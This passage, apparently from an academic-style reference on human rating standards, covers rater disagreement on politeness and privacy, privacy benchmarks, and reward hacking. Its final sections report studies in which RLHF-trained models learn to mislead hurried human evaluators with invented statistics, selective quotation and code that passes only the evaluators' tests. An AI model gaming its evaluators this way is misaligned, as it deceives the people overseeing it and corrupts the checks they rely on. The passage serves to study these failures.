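Members of a community can also disagree. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined how native Arabic speakers rated model responses for cultural appropriateness on a scale of 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most disputed responses had received both a 1 and a 5. The raters had rarely been careless. Most had written coherent explanations but used different and often incompatible criteria. Because the researchers selected the most disputed responses, these cases don't show that such splits are common, but they do show that people who share a language and a broad culture can still judge cultural appropriateness by different standards.

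One way to avoid such splits is to use fewer, more specialised raters. *ADAB* (2026), an Arabic politeness dataset, used two linguists from the project team, both with doctorates. They studied theories of politeness and practised together on 100 examples before they started. They probably applied the categories more consistently than a crowd would have. As with detailed guidelines for hate speech, though, that consistency wouldn't show that other Arabic speakers would accept the categories.

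The community view would face a more serious problem if people couldn't agree on what their community accepts. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports data from 100 Americans who estimated how many people would agree with rules of thumb. Fifty people judged each of 400 rules, and their agreement was no better than chance (alpha = −0.032).

The low agreement is less damaging than it looks, because many of the rules came from online confessions and advice columns, where people tend to write about situations with no obvious answer. The raters also had to choose between bands such as "75%–90%" and "over 90%", so two people could agree that a rule was widely accepted and still give different answers. Most answers may also have fallen in the same band, which lowers alpha. A fairer test would ask people whether specific replies would offend their coworkers, then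 ask the coworkers whether they were offended.

Some disagreement about politeness also comes from what raters know. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a language model that classified remarks by politeness strategy. On 43 remarks that both researchers had classified the same way, the model matched them 91 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. On another team's dataset of feedback about performances, kappa fell to 0.59. Its raters had known what each speaker really thought. If someone says "It was interesting" about a recital and privately gives it 0 out of 3, the remark is a veiled criticism, but nobody could be sure of that from the words alone. The model recognised only one of 14 such criticisms. In these cases the raters disagreed with the model because they had more information, not because they applied a different standard.

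### A diagnosis sent to a doctor and to an employer

Information about the situation matters even more for privacy. Many privacy tests for language models rely on contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting, not that it is kept secret.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Suppose a family doctor sends a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, in confidence. The norms of healthcare allow this, and the patient probably expects it. If the doctor sends the same diagnosis to the patient's employer, only the recipient has changed, but the flow now breaks the norms.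 If the patient asks the doctor to send it to support a request for sick leave, the terms have changed and the flow may be acceptable again. A rater who sees only the diagnosis can't judge any of these cases. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys in which people could interpret a description differently when it left out some of the five features.

Nissenbaum first asks whether a flow of information fits the accepted norms. She presumes in favour of those norms because they often reflect a settled compromise between different interests, but she also asks whether they are legitimate, given the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. An employer may have a real interest in hiring healthy people, but patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes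 other people's. A norm that let employers see diagnoses would therefore undermine the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can support sharing information against a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that this second question makes the theory easy to manipulate. He expects that if courts adopted the theory, companies with expensive lawyers would persuade judges that new uses of data served some worthwhile purpose. He also quotes James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts. If Rule is right, people could disagree about privacy even after agreeing on all five features and on the existing norms. Some answers could still be better than others, just as they can be when people disagree about the effects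 of policies.

### Where privacy tests get their answers

To score a model on privacy, researchers need to decide which disclosures are wrong. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test called ConfAIde, which sets its standard in several ways across four levels. At the first two levels, the standard is the average opinion of five crowdworkers about how sensitive a type of information is, or whether a particular use of it meets their expectations. These averages correlated at 0.85 with the results of an earlier survey.

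At the third level, a character has a reason to reveal someone else's secret. In one story, Emma knows that Oliver once had a rare blood disease, and Jack, who has just been diagnosed with it, is frightened. For each story, five workers chose between a reply that revealed the secret and one that didn't. Most workers favoured revealing it in only nine of 270 stories, and never by more than three votes to two. But when the researchers asked models a yes-or-no question about whether sharing was acceptable, they counted "no" as correct in every story, including those nine.

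At the fourth level, the researchers set the correct answers without consulting raters. A model had to summarise a meeting without revealing a secret that the participants had agreed to keep from one person. That agreement gave the researchers a basis for judging the summaries.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) based its cases on American privacy regulations, research about vulnerable groups, and suggestions from crowdworkers. It kept a case, even one based on a law, only if at least two of three raters called it sensitive. This is reasonable for a test of shared norms, but it would remove any breach that most people fail to recognise. All 493 remaining cases describe information that should not be shared, so a model that never shared anything would get a perfect score for avoiding leaks.

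Later tests continue to mix these methods. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) used the average ratings of five people with PhD-level education, all at American universities. *CI-Work* (2026), which tests AI agents in companies, took its labels from a language model. Employees with training in corporate privacy checked a sample of 25 cases and agreed with the labels 82.5 to 95 per cent of the time. The paper treats the labels as ground truth but also says that privacy norms follow "a distribution rather than a single truth". The employees' agreement may partly reflect their training, which included a tutorial on contextual integrity from the researchers.

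In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) give human judgment a larger role, writing that it "does not merely label privacy violations but also helps define them". They collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people about pairs of messages written by AI agents. But to check how well models judged these messages, they used their own labels for 30 of the pairs as the gold standard. The raters' majority verdict on whether a message leaked sensitive information agreed only moderately with those labels (kappa = 0.62). If the raters' judgments help define a leak, the researchers need to explain why their own labels should take precedence when the two conflict.

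Tamber and colleagues told their model judges that raters might miss leaks or label them imprecisely. A rater who overlooks a diagnosis in the third paragraph of an email has made a mistake, whatever anyone thinks about sharing it. The researchers may well be better at finding such details, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether the recipient should have received the diagnosis.

### Agreement between people and models

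Other papers compare people and models on related questions. *PiSAs* (2026) tests agents that serve several users, and *MuPPET* (2026) tests assistants in group conversations. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained to rate how private a text is. The table gives agreement beyond chance.

| Study | Question | People with one another | Comparison with labels or models |
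|---|---|---|---|
| *PiSAs* | Is it appropriate to share this item? | 0.92 | 0.73 (test's labels with most people) |
| Shao and colleagues | Is this disclosure sensitive? | 0.79 | – |
| Tamber and colleagues | Does this message leak sensitive information? | 0.56 | 0.45 (models with the researchers) |
| *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* | How private is this text? | 0.54 | 0.74 (model with the average person), 0.51 (with individuals) |
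| *MuPPET* | Does this reply leak private information? | – | 0.87 to 0.92 (model with a human judge) |

People can agree about privacy, at least when the case is well described and there are few raters. With less information, they agree much less. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight people judged how precisely a model's output revealed personal details, without seeing the person's profile, the task or the privacy instructions given to the model. On ten shared items, pairs of raters gave exactly the same answers 39.5 per cent of the time. Two models that followed fixed rules agreed far more often, which the paper attributes to the rules.

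A model can agree with the average person more than people agree with one another. Suppose each person's rating is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated personal part, and that both parts vary equally, so the correlation between two people's ratings is 0.5. A model that outputs only the shared part will have a correlation of about 0.71 with each person (1/√2), and nearly 1 with the average of a large group, because the personal parts cancel out. This would happen whether the personal parts were errors or each person's own standard, so a model's success at predicting the average doesn't show that the average is correct.

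The effect of giving models the raters' explanations is also ambiguous. When Tamber and colleagues showed models what raters had said about another message in the same situation, the models' agreement with the researchers' labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54. This suggests that the raters and researchers shared some understanding of privacy that the models lacked. Agreement between the models also rose, from 0.47 to 0.71 when they judged new messages, but this could happen even if the explanations were wrong, because all the models had read the same ones.

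Researchers need several raters to study disagreement. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that because only one person labelled its data, it can't distinguish a model's errors from ordinary disagreement among people.

### Breaches that nobody notices

People's agreement about both politeness and privacy is sometimes high and sometimes low, so the evidence on agreement doesn't clearly distinguish the two. A better way to compare them is to ask how a whole community could be wrong about each.

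Suppose a clinic sells its patients' diagnoses to employers, who reject the sick applicants, and the patients never find out. The clinic has still breached their privacy. A defender of the community view can accept this, because the sale breaks a norm that the patients hold. The case is harder if everyone knows about the sales and has come to accept them. Nissenbaum can still object that the practice drives people away from doctors. On her definition, a flow of information respects privacy only if it follows *legitimate* norms, so general acceptance isn't enough.

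It is much harder to imagine rudeness that no one in a community would recognise, even if they knew exactly what was said and why. A listener can miss an insult in a language they don't speak, but other people could explain it. We can also criticise manners by their purposes. A rule that junior staff must never contradict their managers may keep a hospital from discovering mistakes, which would be a good reason to abandon it. Until people do, a nurse who bluntly contradicts a surgeon may be right to do so and still be rude by the hospital's standard. A bad rule of manners can still determine what is polite, whereas on Nissenbaum's account a bad privacy norm doesn't determine what respects privacy.

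One could reject her definition and say that the clinic respects privacy by its community's standard, but that the standard is harmful. Privacy would then be much more like politeness. This seems a less natural way to describe the clinic, though, because people who learned what the sales had done to patients would probably say that the patients' privacy had never been properly protected, but would be less likely to say that blunt nurses had been polite all along.

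Politeness therefore favours the community view, which also fits Wright's test and the results on taarof. Individual differences remain, and some replies may have no settled status. Privacy favours a mixed view. The norms of a setting depend on its community, but raters can be wrong about what a flow reveals and what it does to people, and a community can be wrong to accept it. (Courts that ask whether an expectation of privacy is reasonable also have to decide how much acceptance should count.)

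To test this for politeness, researchers could show each request that the Stanford team set aside, in its original conversation, to people from the community where it was posted. They could ask each person how they react to it and how they think other members would react. If members predict one another well, there is probably a shared standard even where personal reactions differ. If they can't, but each gives the same rating again a month later, the evidence would favor the individual view. If they neither predict others nor repeat their own ratings, there may be no standard to measure for those requests.

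For privacy, researchers could ask people about a practice their community accepts, then show them good evidence of its effects, such as how many patients had stopped seeing a doctor because of it. The researchers would need to look at both whether people changed their answers and what they said about their earlier ones. People who said they had been wrong about the practice all along would be treating privacy as something a community can misjudge, while those who said it had been acceptable but the rules should now change would be treating privacy more like manners.

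## What can count as a rater's error

People can make mistakes even when their judgments set the standard. A voter who means to choose one candidate and marks another has made a mistake, even though votes alone decide who wins. Every view of the standard allows for some rater errors, but the views differ on which failures count as errors.

### Six raters and seven failures

Suppose each of the six raters who called "As I said, the answer is no" rude went wrong in a different way. The first clicked "rude" by accident and would correct it if asked. The second misread the conversation and thought the user had written the line. The third didn't know the chatbot had already answered the question, because the developer had left out the earlier messages. The fourth took "rude" to mean "unhelpful". The fifth had no opinion and clicked something because the form required an answer. The sixth didn't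 mind the reply but wrongly believed most people would, and answered for them.

The seventh failure can happen without any rater making a mistake. If the developer hired all ten from a group that minds curtness more than most people do, ten honest answers could misrepresent the community. Weerasooriya and colleagues found in a pilot that 66 per cent of their raters were Democrats, 23 per cent Republicans and 11 per cent independents, so they reserved places for each group in the main study. Race can matter too. Pei and Jurgens found that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other racial groups did.

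The table shows which failures can make a verdict wrong on each view.

| Failure | Independent standard | Community sets it | Panel sets it | Developer sets it | Each rater has their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the vote may stand | Yes | Yes |
| Misread item | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the vote may stand | Yes | Yes |
| Missing context | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the vote may stand | Yes, unless the instructions say to judge the words alone | Yes |
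| Misunderstood question | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the vote may stand | Yes | Yes |
| No opinion | Yes, it is a guess | Yes, if the developer records it as an attitude | No, the vote counts | Yes, if the instructions settle the case | No, there is nothing to depart from |
| False belief about the community | Only if the rater relies on it | Usually | No | Only if the instructions refer to the community | Only if it replaces the rater's own answer |
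| Unrepresentative panel | Only if it lacks relevant experience | Yes, by the developer | Yes, by the developer | No | No, but some standards go unrecorded |

The first four failures count as errors in almost every setting because the rater has judged the wrong thing or recorded the wrong answer. A panel's mistaken verdict may still be final, like the ruling of Hart's scorer. Whether the other three are errors depends much more on what the raters were supposed to do.

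### Answers with no opinion behind them

The fifth rater's problem is familiar from opinion polls. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this also happens when raters judge chatbots. They think developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's.

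They sort answers into four types:

- A non-attitude has no opinion behind it, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but developers should treat it cautiously and try to ask a better question.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, or from a rater who is confused or not reading. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
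- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled. This is the type for which they recommend methods that preserve differences between people.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell these apart. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare a rater's answers to several items that involve the same value. Genuine preferences should mostly pass these checks, but so would some misunderstandings. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent, as will our fourth rater, who thinks "rude" means "unhelpful". Ghafouri and colleagues say that finding such cases takes other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

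The researchers looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies, they found 136 cases in which one person scored replies to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In about half of these, the chatbot's replies differed, which could justify different scores. In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

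The classification relied on the researchers' own sense of what people could have preferences about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations and that they couldn't observe what the raters were thinking.

The second dataset was *PluriHarms*, whose raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores for similar prompts. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version. But raters scored the first version 15 points higher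 on average, so many of them may have seen a difference the researchers had dismissed. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is better evidence of instability, because 22 per cent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart even though the averages were nearly equal.

The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points. According to its appendix, however, the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

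To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6 per cent is probably based on the sum of the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is very close to that figure.

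"Consistent" also has an unusual meaning in this result. The researchers measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts the same person had scored. A rater who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods has widely varying scores, but few people would call that a mistake. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary. Someone who scores everything on an alarming topic as dangerous would look more consistent and have a higher average, which could partly explain why the consistent raters were stricter.

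Even if the measure were perfect, the stricter labels wouldn't necessarily be better. On the community view, unsettled people still belong to the community, so a panel without them may represent it less well. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters improves the trained model.

*PluriHarms* interprets the same ratings as showing differences in values. In its analysis, features of the prompts explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Raters' traits, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict who is inconsistent. Both findings can be right, since a trait could affect how harmful people find a prompt without affecting how consistent their answers are. Most of the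 variation remains unexplained, and individual standards, passing moods and guesses could all contribute to it.

### Whether an unstable answer can help set a norm

An unstable answer is a poor measurement if raters are measuring a standard, but it is harder to say whether it is an error if people's judgments set the standard.

One reason not to count unstable answers toward the standard is that norms tell people what to expect from one another. If someone's mood alone determined whether they found a curt reply rude, others couldn't learn how to avoid offending them. The individual view needs some stability too, because Chew and colleagues define a rater's own truth as that person's stable interpretation of an item. And a rater whose verdict depends on whether a request says "boron control systems" or "boron levels" is responding to the wording rather than the harm.

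A community's answer can be stable even if its members' answers aren't. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 60 per cent chance of calling our reply rude on any given day, independently of the others. On about 95 per cent of days, between 57 and 63 per cent of them will call it rude. A developer could rely on that figure, even though no single person could say what they would answer tomorrow. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues say that a single person who picks one reply over another in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

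People who have never thought about curt software may work out how to react when they first encounter it, and a new norm may form as they hear how others reacted.

These arguments work better for constructed preferences than for non-attitudes. A thousand people tossing coins would also produce a stable figure, about 50 per cent for every reply, so what matters is whether the figure responds to things people would give as reasons. If more people object when the chatbot adds a sneer, and swapping the buttons doesn't change the number, their answers could be part of a norm even though no individual answer is fixed. If the panel sets the standard by voting, a vote cast at random still counts, just as a bored legislator's does, but a panel that voted entirely at random would have little claim to be obeyed.

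### How researchers separate mistakes from differences

One method is to ask raters for their reasons and let them reconsider. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used it to build the sentence-pair dataset that Chew and colleagues later analysed. Four raters gave a one-sentence reason for each label. They later reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and made 7,732 judgments of 1,933 reasons. A label counted as an error only if none of the raters who had given it stood by their own reason.

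In one item, the text said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per preprint, and raters had to say whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater said it did, apparently confusing cents with dollars, and all four raters later rejected that reason. Another said the text contradicted the claim, then changed their mind, although two of the other three thought the reason for that label made sense. Under the researchers' rule, both labels are errors, but a rule based on what the other raters accepted would have kept the second.

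Raters stood by 89 per cent of their reasons. Removing the errors cut the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the labels that most of the other raters accepted cut the average to 1.28 and raised agreement to 0.69. Part of that last rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves the more popular ones. In 92 cases, a rater stood by a reason for answering "neutral" that most of the others didn't accept. The others may have caught a mistake in these cases if the item has one right answer, but not if each rater has their own standard.

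The same procedure would help with some of our six raters. The first would withdraw the slip, and the second and fourth would reveal their misunderstandings as soon as they gave their reasons. The third would need the missing messages. The sixth would say that most people would mind, which would sound fine to anyone who shared that false belief. A rater who reads other people's reasons may also give up an honest reaction just because it is unusual, and this risk is greater with politeness than with logic.

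The researchers behind *ToxiREX* sorted disagreements by their source instead. Three raters went back over their answers about what 47 English comments implied. They corrected the errors they found and put the remaining disagreements into four groups:

- *Orthogonal* disagreements are ones in which both answers are right. One comment about an earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and different raters had described different implications.
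- *Conditional* disagreements merely follow from an earlier one.
- *Subjective* disagreements come from different readings that the raters accept as valid.
- *Disjunct* disagreements fit none of these groups, usually because one rater rejects another's interpretation.

The raters first gave identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of the comments for every question. Errors alone accounted for 2 to 21 per cent of comments, subjective disagreements for up to 19 per cent and disjunct disagreements for up to 9 per cent.

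So much of the apparent disagreement disappeared when the raters looked at it closely. But the researchers chose these 47 comments because the raters already agreed on the first few questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. On that question, agreement across all the English comments was only 0.35 on a scale similar to kappa. The disagreement about whether our reply is rude is more like the cases the researchers left out.

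### When most people misjudge one another

A whole community can share the sixth rater's mistake. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm but think that most others accept it. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) report in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that most students believed their peers were uniformly more comfortable with campus drinking practices than they were. These beliefs couldn't all be true, because the uncomfortable students were one another's peers.

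Researchers can detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own attitude and their estimate of the group's. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a guide to student surveys on the subject, calls the average of people's own attitudes the "actual norm" and the average of their estimates the "perceived norm". A significant difference between the two indicates pluralistic ignorance, as long as the sample represents the group.

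Suppose 20 per cent of a community finds a reply rude, but 80 per cent thinks most people find it rude. A large panel of raters from this community will call the reply polite if they give their own reactions, but rude if they say what they think most people feel. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 68 per cent of the time on either question (0.2² + 0.8²), so checking agreement wouldn't reveal that the panel is wrong about what most people feel.

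The second panel is wrong about people's attitudes, but on Bicchieri's account it may be right about the norm, because people expect one another to disapprove even though few do. Reed College's term "actual norm" suggests instead that the norm is the average of private attitudes. Defenders of the community view have to choose between these two accounts. If expectations make the norm, our sixth rater may have reported it correctly on the basis of a false belief, but if private attitudes make it, the rater got it wrong.

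Raters can also share false beliefs about groups they don't belong to, as Republicans and independents did about Democrats in the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues. In a follow-up, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when giving their own. A shared stereotype could explain both results.

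### Whether all ten raters can be wrong at once

If rudeness doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, all ten raters can be wrong about it, and so can everybody else. More time and information would make error less likely but couldn't rule it out.

If a community sets the standard, all ten raters can be wrong because they come from a different community, share a false belief about their neighbours, or saw the wrong conversation. If Thomasson is right, the community as a whole can't be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient for rudeness. But it can still be wrong about whether this reply is rude, for instance if everyone has seen a doctored version of the conversation.

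If the panel sets the standard, it can still be unanimously wrong when it has to apply a rule, such as one against slighting the user. If it only votes on what the chatbot may say, its decision can't be incorrect, though members may be mistaken about the facts and regret their votes. If the developer sets the standard, even a unanimous panel is wrong when it misapplies the developer's instructions. The developer can also misapply them by labelling a gold question carelessly.

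If each rater has their own standard, the panel has no single correct verdict, but all ten raters can still be wrong by their own standards. Suppose the developer accidentally attached the reply to another user's conversation. The raters would be judging an exchange that never happened, and all of them might change their answers after seeing the real one. But if ten attentive raters have seen the right conversation, understood the question and settled on an opinion, this view implies that none of them is wrong about whether the reply is rude by their own standard.

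## What reward hacking means when human verdicts are the standard

If ten attentive raters can't be wrong about whether a reply is rude, a model that writes replies they find polite seems to have succeeded by definition, not cheated. A student who steals the answer key to an exam has cheated because the exam was supposed to test what the student knew. The raters' verdicts would be more like votes, which decide the winner of an election rather than measuring something else.

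Even if votes alone should decide who wins an election, the wrong candidate can still win. Officials may miscount the votes, a confusing ballot may lead people to mark the wrong name, or people from outside the district may vote. Similar things can go wrong when developers train a model on human verdicts.

### A definition that needs two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, which are rules for scoring behaviour. A policy is a way of behaving, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

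J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one score and lowers the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic earns 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner values the second result twice as much. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, a robot can never earn more for a result the owner values less.

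The formula doesn't identify either reward as the true one. If the owner had cared only about the attic, the same two rewards would still be hackable, but a robot that cleaned only the attic would be doing its job. Skalse and colleagues admit that this symmetry is counter-intuitive. They introduce the true reward when they describe reward hacking in words, as optimising an imperfect proxy and performing poorly on the true reward.

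If the raters' verdicts are both the signal and the goal, J₁ and J₂ are the same. No change of policy can both raise and lower the same score, so a reward can't be hacked with respect to itself, which is the puzzle in formal terms.

That protection is easily lost, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may adopt any policy, including ones that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. Almost any difference between the training signal and the verdicts that set the standard therefore makes hacking possible. (It doesn't make it likely. The definition requires only that a harmful switch exists, not that training would find it.)

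Later definitions differ in how much they depend on a true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a model as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the policy it started from. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) comes closer to doing without a true reward. It defines reward hacking as learning to cater to the preferences of the AI judge used in training, and looks for it by having a stronger AI judge grade the same responses every 20 training steps. The paper says the stronger judge "is not ground truth", so the measurement shows only that the two judges disagree, and we need some reason to trust the stronger one.

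### Three gaps between the signal and the standard

When human verdicts set the standard, a training signal can still depart from it in three ways. This division, and the names for the gaps, are this reference's own:

- The *prediction gap* is between what the reward model predicts and the verdicts that raters would actually give.
- The *conditions gap* is between the verdicts that raters give and the ones they would give under proper conditions, with enough time, attention and context.
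- The *panel gap* is between the panel and the constituting community.

The table gives an invented example of each. The figures are the percentage of people who call, or would call, a reply polite.

| Reply | Reward model's prediction | Panel's actual verdict | Panel under proper conditions | Community under proper conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Refusal with "thank you" in every sentence | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
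| Apology that mocks an earlier message the raters can't see | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Chummy refusal that a young panel likes | 90 | 90 | 90 | 45 |

Training would favour each of the last three replies over the plain refusal, even though the community would prefer the plain refusal. The repeated thanks exploit the prediction gap, because the reward model has learned that thanking people is polite but not that it can become absurd. The mocking apology exploits the conditions gap, and the chummy refusal exploits the panel gap. We can explain each failure by comparing some people's judgments with other judgments or with a prediction of them. Someone who believes in an independent standard would add a column for whether the reply really is polite.

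### When the reward model mispredicts the verdict

The prediction gap is the best studied of the three, though mostly in experiments without human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines what happens as a developer optimises harder against a reward model. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them.

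They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the gold judge's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected responses have moved from what the original model would write, and α and β depend on the reward model. In the formula, the score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

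Random error in the smaller model explains only part of this. Suppose its score is the gold score plus noise with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average can then be expected to have a gold score only one point above average, because noise accounts for half of its advantage. Choosing higher-scoring responses would still improve the gold score somewhat. For the gold score to fall, the smaller model must also have a more systematic error, such as continuing to reward extra thanks.

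The gold judge was itself a model, so these results don't show how people's approval would have changed. But Gao and colleagues defined its output as the ground truth, and the smaller models were hackable whether or not the gold judge detected any quality independent of its own verdicts. So reward hacking can occur when the signal differs from the verdicts of the judge that counts, even without a standard that is independent of all judges.

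Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much additional labelling helps. Their gold judge was also a model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained much smaller reward models on these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The best gold score they could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

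The pattern still held, though a little less closely, when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels. They left tests with human preferences for future work. If human verdicts behave the same way, hiring more raters will narrow the prediction gap only slowly, and developers will also have to limit how hard they optimise. They can at least find this kind of hacking by showing people the model's replies, because raters who see "thank you" in every sentence will say that it sounds ridiculous.

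### When raters approve what they would reject on a closer look

Asking the raters again doesn't help if the model has learned to mislead them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. They distinguished the reward developers want, the ratings people give, and the automatic reward used in training.

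In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it. The researchers compared the same model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on the public's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests.

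| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks. They got better at defending wrong answers, with invented statistics, selective quotation and more consistent arguments. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but its mistake was easy to spot. The evaluators hadn't become lazy, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. (*Correlated Proxies* might not count any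 of this as reward hacking, because its definition requires the true reward to fall, not just to stand still.)

The reading task illustrates the conditions gap particularly well because human judges also supplied its answer key. Three to five people had chosen the correct answers with no time limit, so the experiment compared hurried verdicts with unhurried ones. But the unhurried judges were trying to report what the passage said, which doesn't depend on their verdicts.

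Applying this to politeness takes an extra step. A hurried rater might see "I'm sorry" in "I'm sorry you found that hard to follow" and approve the reply, then notice on a second reading that it blames the user. If attentive people's judgments determine what is polite, the reply was never polite, and a model that learned to write such apologies has hacked its reward. Wen and colleagues didn't test anything like this, but the mechanism seems similar because the model would be learning which faults people overlook.

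Newer studies support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating. In its simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was very high when people saw an explanation that argued only for the answer, and lowest when they saw the answer's merits and weaknesses together. This suggests improving the conditions under which raters judge before blaming the raters.

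### The flattering update to GPT-4o

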